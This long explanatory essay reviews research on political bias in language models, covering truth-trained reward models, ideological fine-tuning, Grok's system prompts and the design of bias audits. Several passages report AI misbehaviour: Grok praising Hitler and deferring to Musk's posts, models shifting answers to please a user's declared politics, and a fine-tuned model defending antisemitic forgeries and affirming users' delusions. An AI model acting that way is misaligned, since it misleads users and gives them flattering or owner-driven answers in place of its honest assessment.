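Explicit political content in the "plain facts" is unlikely to explain the lean, because the team removed it before training the 12 combinations. They searched the datasets for political keywords and read the matching examples. About 2 percent of TruthfulQA touched on politics, and less than 1 percent of each of the other datasets did. SciQ, for instance, had 35 examples about climate change. One question asked what is mainly to blame for recent global warming, and the correct answer was "human actions".

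Style is harder to rule out. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain "not" more often, a model that learns to score statements with "not" lower will lean left without learning anything about politics. To test this, the team trained a much simpler classifier on each dataset. It counts single words and two- or three-word sequences, so it can pick up these patterns but has no knowledge of the world. If it leaned the same way as the language models, style would be a likely cause.

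On the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, the simple classifier leaned the same way as the language models, and Fulay and colleagues accept that style may be the best explanation for that dataset. On the other three datasets, the classifier's lean had no clear relation to that of the language models, and they conclude that style does not explain most of the effect.

That conclusion may be too strong, because a language model can detect kinds of wording that a word counter can't. The paper prints ten true and ten false statements from FEVER. Seven of the false ones contain a negative or restrictive expression, such as "only", "incapable" or "refused", and none of the true ones does. In the printed sample of political pairs, many of the right-leaning statements are objections: subsidies "distort the market", a basic income "discourages work", and spending on public transport "should be minimized".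 A language model that has learned to score "incapable" lower might also score "distort" lower, because it can represent both as negative, while a word counter would not connect the two. These samples are small, and nobody seems to have tested the idea, but it would be easy to test by rewriting the political pairs so that both sides are equally positive.

SciQ has a different flaw, which is that a model could do well on it by learning to prefer fluent sentences. Its false statements come from putting a wrong answer into a correct sentence, which produces odd phrases such as "protective energy from a warm cola".

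### The lean on each topic

The paper's topic results are easy to misread. Fulay and colleagues fitted a regression to the reward scores:

r = model + topic + βR + δ_topic R

Here R is 1 for a right-leaning statement and 0 for a left-leaning one. The paper lists β once, as the main effect, and a separate δ for each topic. The lean on a topic is the sum β + δ_topic. A negative sum favours the left, which is the opposite of the sign convention for B, the earlier measure of lean. In the ordinary reward models, for example, β is −0.516 and the δ for immigration is +0.167, so the lean on immigration is −0.349, well to the left even though its δ is positive.

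The table gives these sums for nine of the 15 topics.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.669 | −0.232 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.538 | −0.124 |
| Renewable energy | −0.860 | −0.111 |
| Immigration | −0.349 | −0.101 |
| Climate change | −1.371 | −0.066 |
| Minimum wage | −0.599 | −0.014 |
| Healthcare | −0.544 | +0.017 |
| Taxation | +0.125 | +0.031 |
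| Death penalty | −0.483 | +0.151 |

The truth-trained models lean left much less than the ordinary reward models. With all 15 topics weighted equally, the average score is about −0.04 for the truth-trained models and −0.67 for the ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because these are raw scores and the models may score on different scales. Still, it gives little reason to think that truthfulness is the main source of the ordinary models' left lean.

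Neither better recognition of facts nor a general preference for left-wing statements explains the pattern across topics by itself. The lean is smaller on climate change, where the scientific evidence is strong, than on LGBTQ+ rights, where the statements are mostly about values. If the models had only become better at recognising facts, climate change should show one of the largest leans. The death penalty has the second-largest lean of any topic, and it favours the right, which a general preference for left-wing statements would not produce.

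A bias against negative wording would fit the results on the death penalty, where the left usually objects, but it fits those on taxation less well, since the right usually objects there. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned associations with particular issues during pre-training, which would allow the direction of the political lean to vary by topic.

### What the experiment leaves out

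The experiment's main gap is the lack of a control. A Pythia model doesn't produce reward scores until someone trains it to, so there was no earlier political lean to compare with. The experiment therefore shows that truth-trained reward models lean left, but not that truth training moved them there. Training the same models to prefer polite text, or correct arithmetic, would show whether they lean left whatever they are trained to prefer. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether truth produces more or less political bias than other training goals.

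There is reason to expect a control to lean left as well. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that reward models inherit values from the models they are built on. Ceron and colleagues found that the training data they examined leaned left and that the models' political behaviour correlated highly with it. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) classified 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that those trained to follow instructions generally lean further left, although the measurements were often unstable. The trend with size may not be specific to truth training either, because Gurgurov and colleagues found that larger instruction-trained models lean further toward the libertarian left.

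The models are also small and old by current standards, and a single language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote all the political pairs. The team did not use its reward models to train a chatbot, so it is unclear whether a lean this small would affect what a chatbot writes. No one seems to have directly replicated the work on newer models.

### Slanted answers that are still defensible

The statements in that experiment were meant to have no slant. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, studied answers that are accurate enough to defend but emphasise different things. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers, then tested it on subjects the training had not covered.

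Their main datasets contain answers to the same 200 economics questions, written from a right-leaning, a left-leaning or a balanced point of view. One question is what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer emphasizes that taxes on capital discourage investment, and argues for taxing consumption instead. The left-leaning answer emphasizes that wealth is concentrated at the top, and argues for ending the lower tax rates on capital gains. Both answers are dry and academic, and the writing instructions prohibited mentioning parties, politicians or culture-war topics.

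A judge model scored answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the shift on each prompt is

Δ = s_after − s_before

where s is the average score over repeated answers. Across ten subject areas, including criminal justice, health and history before 1900, right-leaning economics moved the model by an average of −0.20 and left-leaning economics by +0.20. All ten areas moved in the expected direction in both cases. On neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, the shifts were only −0.02 and +0.05.

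Some answers became extreme. The model trained on right-leaning economics attributed racial disparities mainly to skills and preferences. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the model trained on left-leaning economics wrote that redistributing power "typically requires the credible threat or actuality of violence".

The result does not depend on one judge, since three other judge models gave the same direction for nearly all the significant shifts. The size of the shifts did vary by judge. The two averages were −0.14 and +0.24 with GPT-4o and −0.21 and +0.15 with Claude Sonnet 5, so the study can't establish whether a model moves more easily to the left or to the right. In a test with no judge, the model chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 159 questions. It chose the left-leaning answer 70 percent of the time before training, 42 percent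 after training on right-leaning economics and 86 percent after training on left-leaning economics.

The model's politics also shifted when the team trained it on questions and answers published by think tanks instead of synthetic text. Text from the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute moved it right by 0.07, and text from the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress moved it left by 0.11. Because this material was openly political, it is a weaker test of whether the effects of narrow training spread.

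Training on statements of taste, which are neither true nor false, can also shift a model's politics. In another dataset, 100 short answers express musical taste, such as a preference for country music over hip-hop or the reverse. The country version moved the model right by about 0.22 on average, and the hip-hop version moved it left by about 0.15. On the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German quiz that matches voters with parties, GPT-4.1's answers originally matched the Greens' most closely. After training on the country version, they matched those of the far-right AfD most closely. Some of the training answers contain cultural attitudes, such as a dislike of "filthy" lyrics, but none mentions a party or a policy.

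This fits the persona hypothesis, in which the model infers what kind of person would give the answers it learns from. It is also the best evidence so far that fine-tuning can activate a political group's positions without relying on facts. The right-leaning and left-leaning economics answers were both defensible, yet they moved the model in opposite directions. A dataset's political effect therefore depends on which accurate claims its answers include, not only on whether they are accurate. Lists of plain facts leave much less room for this kind of selection, so truthfulness training like that used by Fulay and colleagues should have a weaker effect.

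### Why "balanced" answers moved the model right

Balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right by 0.05 on average, and the shift was significant in all ten areas. Graham and colleagues take this as a sign that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to the original model.

The model may instead have moved toward the centre. Its average score before training was 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. The team also compared the model's answers with those of Americans in opinion surveys, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. After balanced training, the model's similarity to Democrats rose from 0.709 to 0.724, and to Republicans from 0.662 to 0.690. A model that had simply become more conservative should not have moved closer to Democrats.

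The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. On the economic scale of the Political Compass Test, balanced training moved the model from −8.4 to −3.5, slightly further right than training on right-leaning economics did (−4.0). Balanced answers also produced a larger shift than right-leaning ones in Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model from Google (−0.06 versus −0.04).

A developer who trains a left-leaning model on careful, even-handed answers could therefore measure a shift to the right, and the same answers might move a right-leaning model to the left. Interpreting such a shift requires knowing the model's political leaning before training.

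### Previewing and diluting the effect

Graham and colleagues propose a way to predict how a dataset will change a model's politics before training on it, which takes little compute. They put five of the dataset's questions and answers into the original model's prompt, tell the model to continue with the same style and values on every subject, and measure the model's politics. On new economics questions, this reproduced most of the shift that training causes.

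On other subjects, the preview usually showed most of the shift for left-leaning economics. For right-leaning economics, it showed almost no shift in most areas, and on criminal justice it moved left by 0.11 while the trained model moved right by 0.31. A clear shift in the preview is therefore a useful warning, but a model may still shift after training when the preview shows little change.

The team also diluted the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers about programming and everyday tasks. With left-leaning economics, the average shift fell from 0.20 to 0.10 but remained significant in all ten areas. With right-leaning economics, it fell from 0.20 to 0.02 and remained significant in only two, environment and science. Graham and colleagues suggest that a rightward shift is easier to dilute because GPT-4.1 already leans left. If so, mixing in generic data would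 tend to return a model to its original lean rather than to neutrality.

The shifts also depended on tone, shrinking to −0.13 and +0.16 when the team rewrote the same economic arguments in the plain, conversational style of a chatbot. This supports the earlier suggestion that examples resembling ordinary assistant answers have less political effect.

### Training on pseudoscience

The experiment that comes closest to testing the relation between truth and politics is about food safety. Graham and colleagues wrote three sets of answers to the same 100 questions. The first is accurate and scientific. The second keeps the accurate content but is written in the style of a wellness magazine. The third is pseudoscience, with advice such as trusting one's senses over thermometers, and is the only dataset in the study that is false by design.

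The team then gave the models 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views and 85 for extreme left-wing views. A judge scored each answer from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. A separate test used 40 prompts in which users described dangerous delusions or plans, and measured how firmly the models pushed back.

| Training data | Extremity, right-wing prompts | Extremity, left-wing prompts | Pushback on delusions |
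|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Scientific food safety | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Accurate, wellness tone | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Food pseudoscience | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Right-leaning music | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Left-leaning music | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.81 |

Training GPT-4.1 on pseudoscience raised its right-wing and left-wing extremism scores by about the same amount, 0.54 and 0.49. If the model linked falsehood mainly with the right, the right-wing score should have risen more. The test can detect a one-sided change, since right-leaning music raised the right-wing score far more than the left-wing one.

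The model's answers suggest that it had instead learned to endorse claims that challenged mainstream opinion, whichever political side they favoured. It defended the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, partly on the ground that official sources were so eager to debunk it, and it played down the number of deaths at Tiananmen Square. This pattern resembles the second dimension in the Community Notes data, trust in institutions, which was largely independent of left and right. For this model, the opposite of "true" may be closer to "anti-establishment" than to "conservative" or "liberal".

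The model had also become much more inclined to agree with users, and it pushed back on almost none of the delusions. Many of the political prompts invite agreement with an extreme view, so it may simply have agreed with whatever the prompt implied. The training also did some general damage. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 94.6 to 78.4 percent, while every other model in the study stayed within about one point of the original.

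The scores are not very precise. The two sets of prompts have separate scoring instructions, so 0.63 and 0.60 are not on exactly the same scale. When the team repeated the right-wing test with five answers per prompt instead of three, the score for right-leaning economics rose from 0.28 to 0.40. The 0.03 difference between the two sides is therefore negligible, but the tests could have missed a moderate difference.

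Training on falsehoods also doesn't simply reverse the effect of training on truth. Training on scientific answers barely changed GPT-4.1, which was already close to the scientific end of the team's scale and had little room to move. It moved Gemma slightly to the right, by 0.03, with an interval that excludes zero. Training on pseudoscience produced no clear shift in Gemma according to the judge, but it lowered the share of left-leaning answers in the forced-choice test from 39 to 27 percent.

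The rightward shift on Gemma is small and, like the effect of balanced economics, could be a move toward the centre. But it shows that training on accurate science doesn't always push a model left. Together with the death penalty result, it suggests that the direction of the shift depends on the model and the material.

### Instructing a chatbot to seek the truth

A developer can also tell a model to be truthful in its system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. This is much quicker than training. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

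xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had led the chatbot to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An article from The Verge, copied by TechYes as *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, reports that the instructions described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and named truth-seeking and neutrality as its core beliefs. In early July 2025, xAI added two further instructions, which the independent AI researcher Simon Willison reproduces. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. It was also not to avoid politically incorrect claims, "as long as they are well substantiated". A version from the middle of that month, which survives in an unofficial copy titled *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), asked for "empirical evidence" and a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

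The New York Times measured the effect of such changes. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. They also tested a business version that runs without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This comparison, a kind of control that the reward-model experiment lacked, suggests that the instructions caused much of the difference.

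FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as reporting that, by 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. These counts alone are weak evidence of an overall shift. If 22 answers had moved right and 14 left, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The division between economic and social questions is more informative, because chance alone would probably not produce it.

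Individual answers show the changes more clearly. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it said that data linked the left to more violent incidents. On 8 July it said the number of genders was potentially infinite, but by 11 July it said there were two.

Grok also produced far worse output that month, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Willison first suspected the instruction about politically incorrect claims. A later statement from the Grok account attributed the output to other instructions, which were missing from the prompts xAI had published. In these, Grok was instructed not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. By that account, the worst answers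 came from imitating users rather than from pursuing truth.

An instruction may have this much effect only on some models. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a small change to the prompt could make other companies' chatbots racist. Grok's earlier training probably affected how it responded to the change.

### Whose idea of truth?

A system prompt can change which sources a model relies on and what kind of speaker it imitates, even though it gives the model no new facts about crime or taxes. xAI's instructions combined a general request for truth with specific, politically slanted advice about whom to distrust. Complaints about the mainstream media and political correctness are more common on the American right, so a model might infer a conservative speaker from the wording alone. An instruction to seek the truth, trust public health agencies and be suspicious of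 corporate-funded research could have the opposite effect.

Several of the changes followed Musk's objections. When Grok wrote that right-wing violence tends to be more deadly, a claim that multiple studies support according to The Decoder, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Grok's later answer made the left look worse, but it compared the number of incidents rather than the number of deaths, so the two answers don't strictly contradict each other.

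Another correction involved a value judgment rather than a factual error. WBUR (2025) reports that Grok had named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would fix this by morning, and Grok's answer became low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of his. Neither answer is simply true or false, because people can agree on the evidence about both threats and still rank them differently.

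Fortune (2025) describes a similar case, in which Grok told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation. This answer mixes predictions with a judgement about which outcomes are bad. An instruction to seek truth might make the predictions more accurate, but it can't determine which outcomes the model should count as bad.

Willison found that Grok 4, released that July, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering when a user asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. xAI said the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for those of the company or its owner. The company then told Grok to rely on "independent analysis" instead. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI acknowledged that deferring to Musk is not right for a truth-seeking AI.

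TechCentral reports that Musk blamed answers he disliked on Grok's having trained on the internet, which he said was "overrun with woke nonsense". Ceron and colleagues found a political imbalance in training data, which gives his complaint some basis, but an imbalance of opinion doesn't show which answers are wrong. A developer who moves a model toward their own views needs an independent check of accuracy to tell whether they are correcting a bias or adding one.

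The phrase "truth-seeking" may have acquired political associations for Grok. In a role-play about police cameras in *PoliticsBench* (2026), Grok described its values as rooted in xAI's truth-seeking and as giving priority to "individual sovereignty". It then connected seeking truth with preferring liberty to control, which is a value rather than a factual finding. This is a single answer, and models' descriptions of themselves are often unreliable.

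More recent versions of Grok behave differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested that July. Grok 3 took a position on abortion no more than 8 percent of the time, both when users first asked for one and when they first pressed for an answer. Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives. When the study followed the abortion conversations with a question about gun control, Grok was the only system tested whose answers mirrored the political identity the user had shown earlier. If a chatbot reports its own best assessment of the evidence, its answers should not depend on the user's political identity.

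The Grok case is a poor test of truthfulness instructions in general because xAI changed several things at once. To separate their effects, a researcher could start with the version without a system prompt, add only a request to answer truthfully, and then add the lines about the media and political correctness one at a time. Running the same questions with matching lines aimed at the other political side would show how much of the shift comes from the request for truth and how much from the political cues around it.

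## How can a bias audit tell accuracy from partisanship?

Judging whether xAI's changes made Grok more or less biased requires some idea of how an unbiased chatbot would answer. Under the symmetry standard, an unbiased model treats matched left and right content alike, while under the accuracy standard, its errors do not depend on which side a claim favours. A model can easily meet both standards when the two sides' claims are true equally often, but if one side's claims are true more often, it can meet both only if it is as likely to accept a false claim as a true one.

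### A perfect model that looks biased

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 50 factual claims that people on the left tend to make and 50 that people on the right tend to make. In this invented example, 40 of the left's claims and 30 of the right's are true, though swapping the sides would not affect the argument. A model that knows every answer affirms 80 percent of the left's claims and 60 percent of the right's. By the symmetry standard, which expects equal rates, it leans left by 20 points even though it has made no mistakes.

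At least one published measure would give the same verdict. For each side, *Only a Little to the Left* takes the share of statements a model agrees with, minus the share it disagrees with, and then computes

bias = (Bias_right − Bias_left) / 2

Negative scores mean a left lean. The perfect model has a Bias_left of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and a Bias_right of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it scores −0.2. The score does not depend on whether the statements are true. That is reasonable for statements of political attitude, which make up most of the paper's test, but it would mislead an auditor who applied the formula to claims about crime rates or vaccines.

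The remedy is to compare the model's mistakes on each side instead of its answers. Two rates are necessary, because a model can affirm something false or reject something true:

f = false claims affirmed / all false claims (wrong acceptances)

r = true claims rejected / all true claims (wrong rejections)

The table gives these rates for four imaginary models, with the left-coded figure first in each cell.

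| Model | Claims affirmed | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80% / 60% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Even affirmations | 70% / 70% | 0% / 25% | 12.5% / 0% |
| Even errors | 74% / 58% | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
| Partisan errors | 90% / 50% | 50% / 0% | 0% / 17% |

The three imperfect models all judge 45 of the 50 claims on each side correctly, so overall accuracy does not distinguish them. The "even affirmations" model passes the symmetry test by rejecting five true left-coded claims and affirming five false right-coded ones, all errors that favour the right. Ten more left-coded than right-coded claims are true, so a model must make at least ten such errors to affirm equal numbers from both sides. The "partisan errors" model's mistakes all favour the left.

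An auditor can also work out how large a gap in affirmations to expect from an even-handed model. If p is the share of a side's claims that are true, the model affirms a share

a = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

and if its error rates are the same on both sides, the gap is

a_L − a_R = (p_L − p_R)(1 − r − f)

For the "even errors" model, the formula gives a gap of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which matches the table. A gap suggests bias only if it differs from this figure. The formula gives zero whenever r + f = 1, so a model that flips a coin or affirms everything passes the symmetry test even though it is useless.

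Research on fairness in automated decisions draws the same distinction. Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Equalised odds requires the lender to approve the same share of those who would repay, and the same share of those who would default, in each group. In symbols,

demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | L) = P(Ŷ = 1 | R)

equalised odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, L) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, R), for y = 0 and y = 1

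In an audit, Ŷ is 1 if the model affirms a claim, Y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and L and R are the two political sides. For factual claims, symmetry corresponds to demographic parity, and accuracy corresponds to equalised odds.

Equal error rates can also make a model's verdicts unequally reliable, which is a known problem in the parallel case. The "even errors" model rejects 13 left-coded claims, of which 4 are true (31 percent), and 21 right-coded claims, of which 3 are true (14 percent). Its rejections of left-coded claims therefore deserve less trust. Making the verdicts equally reliable would generally require unequal error rates. The invented news homepages example raised the same problem. Auditors have to decide whether a model may use a claim's politics as evidence about its truth, because statistics alone will not settle that.

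Measuring error rates also requires many claims. Only ten of the left-coded claims in the example are false, so a single mistake changes the wrong acceptance rate by ten points. An audit would need about 200 false claims from each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between wrong acceptance rates of 10 and 20 percent.

### Choosing and labelling the claims

The rates at which a model accepts false claims and rejects true ones depend on how hard the claims are to judge, though not on how many of each side's claims are true. If the false right-coded claims are famous hoaxes and the false left-coded ones are subtle misreadings of statistics, a model will probably accept more of the left-coded ones and appear to favour the left. It would help to match the two sides' claims for difficulty, measured for instance by how often people with no party preference misjudge them.

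Wrong labels can make an accurate model look partisan. Suppose the auditor's labellers mark five of the 30 true right-coded claims as false. The list then contains 25 right-coded claims labelled false, and the perfect model affirms the five that are actually true. Its wrong acceptance rate is 20 percent on the right and zero on the left, which looks like a right-wing bias. A model that shared the labellers' mistakes would get a perfect score.

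An auditor could have politically balanced panels label the claims, or use a rule like the one behind Community Notes, which requires agreement between people who usually disagree. But either method would tend to drop the claims on which the sides disagree most, which are the ones that matter most to an audit. The auditor could instead report error rates under several sets of labels, including one from each party's supporters. A finding that holds under every set would be hard to blame on the labellers, just as the gap in sharing unreliable news was hard to blame on left-wing raters once it also appeared in Republicans' ratings.

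It is not always obvious which side a claim favours, either. For *Only a Little to the Left*, two of the researchers independently judged whether agreeing with each statement was left-wing or right-wing. Their judgments matched well but not perfectly, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The side a claim favours can also change. Many Republicans used to warn about the cost of tariffs, but since Donald Trump took up tariffs, the same warning counts as criticism of a Republican policy.

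Some claims have no clear answer yet, and an audit that labels them "true" or "false" would penalize a model for being properly uncertain. These claims need a third label, and the audit should score whether the model conveys the uncertainty equally well whichever political side would prefer a firm answer.

### Questions of value

"The death penalty should be abolished" has no truth label, so an auditor can't count wrong acceptances or rejections of it and can only check for symmetry. Many political statements combine a factual claim with a value judgement, and these are better split so that only the factual claim counts towards the error rates. For example, research can address whether executions deter murder, but not whether the state may execute people if doing so deters murder.

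On questions of value, an auditor can check whether the model writes equally good essays for both sides, hedges equally on each, and offers unprompted opinions equally rarely. A model can pass these checks without saying that both positions are correct.

Deciding which positions deserve equal treatment is difficult. Hall (2025), in *AI's Political Architecture*, recalls that in February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini answered that this was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer, but the example shows why an audit cannot require equal treatment for every pair of opposites. One workable rule would be to include a question only if a substantial share of each party's supporters hold the position that the audit assigns to them. The questions would then change with public opinion, so a model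 could fail next year's audit without having changed.

### Must an aligned model lean left?

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that models trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias". He says that avoiding harm and treating people fairly are priorities of the left, and that honesty means following the best evidence and expert consensus, which parts of the right reject. If he is right, a left lean is a sign that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) has worked, and researchers who treat it as a defect are arguing against alignment itself. His conclusion could rest on facts, on values, or on how he characterises left and right.

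His factual examples are climate change denial and vaccine scepticism, which he describes as more common on the far right. An honest model will contradict these claims, so a test with many of them will show it affirming fewer claims from the right than from the left. As in the worked example, this gap can appear even if the model errs at the same rate on both sides' claims. The gap also depends on which claims the test includes, since a test with more false claims from the left would make the same model look right-wing. Facts about the climate also don't explain why a model would favour higher taxes on the wealthy.

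Hagendorff also cites Fulay and colleagues as evidence that making models more truthful increases their left-leaning bias. Their experiment doesn't establish an increase, because it has no measure of the models' political lean before the truth training. And Hagendorff writes that positions which respect scientific facts are "more often centrist or left-leaning", which would predict a shift toward the centre as much as toward the left.

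The argument from values is more convincing. Hagendorff points out that developers' published principles emphasise harm and fairness but leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives tend to weigh more heavily than liberals do. This omission could well tilt a model's answers on moral questions. But any such tilt would come from what developers chose to write, and they could choose differently.

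A rule against harm also leaves most political disputes open, because it favors the left or right only once someone decides which harms count and how much. Opponents of abortion count the harm to the fetus, and supporters count the harm of forced pregnancy. People who want longer prison sentences are thinking of future victims, while their opponents are thinking of prisoners and their families.

Much of the paper's case depends on how it describes the left and the right. Hagendorff cites research that associates the left with openness, reflective thinking and comfort with complexity, and the right with cognitive rigidity and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. He adds that left-led governments tend to spend less on the military and do more to reduce inequality, and observes that the aims of alignment resemble the left's traits and policies. But the average personality of a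 group's members is weak evidence about whether its positions are correct. And lower military spending counts as an ethical advantage only for someone who already doubts that military strength keeps the peace, so the choice of criteria in this part of the argument presupposes its conclusion.

Hagendorff rejects neutrality because he thinks it implies moral relativism or indifference to harm. That is a fair objection to giving a false claim about vaccines equal weight, but a much weaker one to a model that presents the cases for and against the death penalty and leaves the user to weigh them. His argument does support the more modest claim that the way developers currently define harm and fairness probably tilts models left on some value questions.

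He also says models' political lean seems to enter in post-training, rather than simply coming from internet text. That is at least uncertain, because Ceron and colleagues found that models' positions correlated highly with those in their pre-training data.

### Short answers and forced choices

Most published audits don't separate facts from values, and some leave little room for balanced answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a 2026 test in which the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, did so in 50 percent, Claude Opus 4.8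 in 43 percent and Grok 4.3 in 40 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the rest.

The test seems to have used about 30 questions, so the difference between Claude and Grok is a single answer. Several questions were mainly about values, such as whether to tax the wealthy more or keep the death penalty. Others had one side that few people defend. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour when the models were asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. The test would count a flat "no" as left-leaning, although it is doubtful that most conservatives would answer "yes".

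The Post also told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at the level of a 14-year-old's schoolwork. An independent repeat of the test suggests that these instructions caused much of the result. With them, GPT-5.5 again gave left-only answers about 80 percent of the time. Without the word limit, the share fell to 62 percent, and without any of the instructions, it fell to 34 percent. Keeping only the questions on which at least 30 percent of each party supports its assigned side lowered it to 16 percent. The same steps lowered Claude Opus 4.8's share from 38 percent to zero.

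Still, the format doesn't explain everything. An answer can present both sides and still favour one through its choice of evidence or its final recommendation, and a count of one-sided answers would not include it. When other AI models scored the same unrestricted answers more strictly, for any preference between the sides, they found some preference for the left in 73 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 30 percent of Claude's. These figures are uncertain because AI models did the scoring.

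The results also suggest that a left lean is not inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a mainstream chatbot, answered almost every question with both sides' arguments, even in 30 words. It should not have been able to do this if harmlessness and honesty required one-sided answers.

Multiple-choice questionnaires restrict answers even more. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam argues that a model forced to agree or disagree with "The government should regulate corporations more" cannot reply that there are good arguments on both sides. A left-wing score might then reflect a political preference, or merely the model's default answers when it cannot qualify them.

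Tam compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 open-ended prompts, most of them political. The base version, which was not trained to follow instructions, often took a side. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and it called abortion access a right. The instruction-trained version described Medicare for All neutrally and began listing arguments for and against abortion access.

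Tam then scored each prompt along the partisan direction from the congressional tweets. The scores covered a range of 1.75 in the base version and only 0.40 in the instruction-trained version. Nearly all of the instruction-trained scores were on the Republican side of zero, with an average of 0.17, but Tam found the model's open-ended answers balanced. Questionnaires often place models like this one on the left. An auditor who used only one of these measures could therefore conclude that the model leans left, leans slightly right or favours neither side.

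The study covers one small model, and a balanced answer to a neutral prompt does not guarantee balance elsewhere. In Tam's steering experiments, the instruction-trained version could still produce partisan text. An audit of default answers therefore gives little evidence of what a model will write for a user whose politics it can infer.

### How the auditor and the wording affect the answers

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models three sets of political questions, including 1,540 items from Pew Research Center surveys, and collected 30,990 responses. For the Pew items, they measured whether a model's answers were closer to Democrats' or Republicans'. On the 500 items that divided the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats 70 to 77 percent of the time.

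Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican and asked for the model's view. The share of items on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats' fell to between 14 and 43 percent, so every model answered more like Republicans. When the asker identified as a progressive Democrat, the share rose to between 85 and 93 percent. Törnberg and Schimmel report that the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one, measured by the distance between the models' answers and the survey responses. The imbalance is smaller when measured in shares of items, which shifted 28 to 62 points to the right and 10 to 17 to the left. The models also had less room to move left.

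Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models already assume a left-leaning asker in an ordinary audit. When asked to describe the asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94 percent of the time. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75 percent of the time on average, not far below the 87 percent for an asker who claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

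This is suggestive, but a model's prediction of the answer other people want might just be the answer it would give anyway. Introducing the asker as an academic who audits AI barely changed the answers. That would happen if the models were already answering as if to an academic, but also if the asker's identity had no effect until someone mentioned a political party. Törnberg and Schimmel also cite as evidence that models which leaned further left at first moved further right (a correlation of 0.80). But six models are too few for a precise estimate, and the correlation would arise automatically if all of them gave a declared conservative roughly the same answers.

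Whatever their cause, these shifts can be used to check a model's factual accuracy without truth labels. If a model affirms a claim for a Democrat and denies it for a Republican, one of the two answers must be wrong. If this happens for 20 percent of claims, the model's average error rate across the two conditions is at least 10 percent.

The same check works for wording. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one experiment they changed only the politically loaded words in a question, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". This moved the models' positions an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale toward the side that favours the wording. Models with public weights switched sides between the two versions in 16.9 percent of pairs,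 and closed commercial models did so in 4.2 percent.

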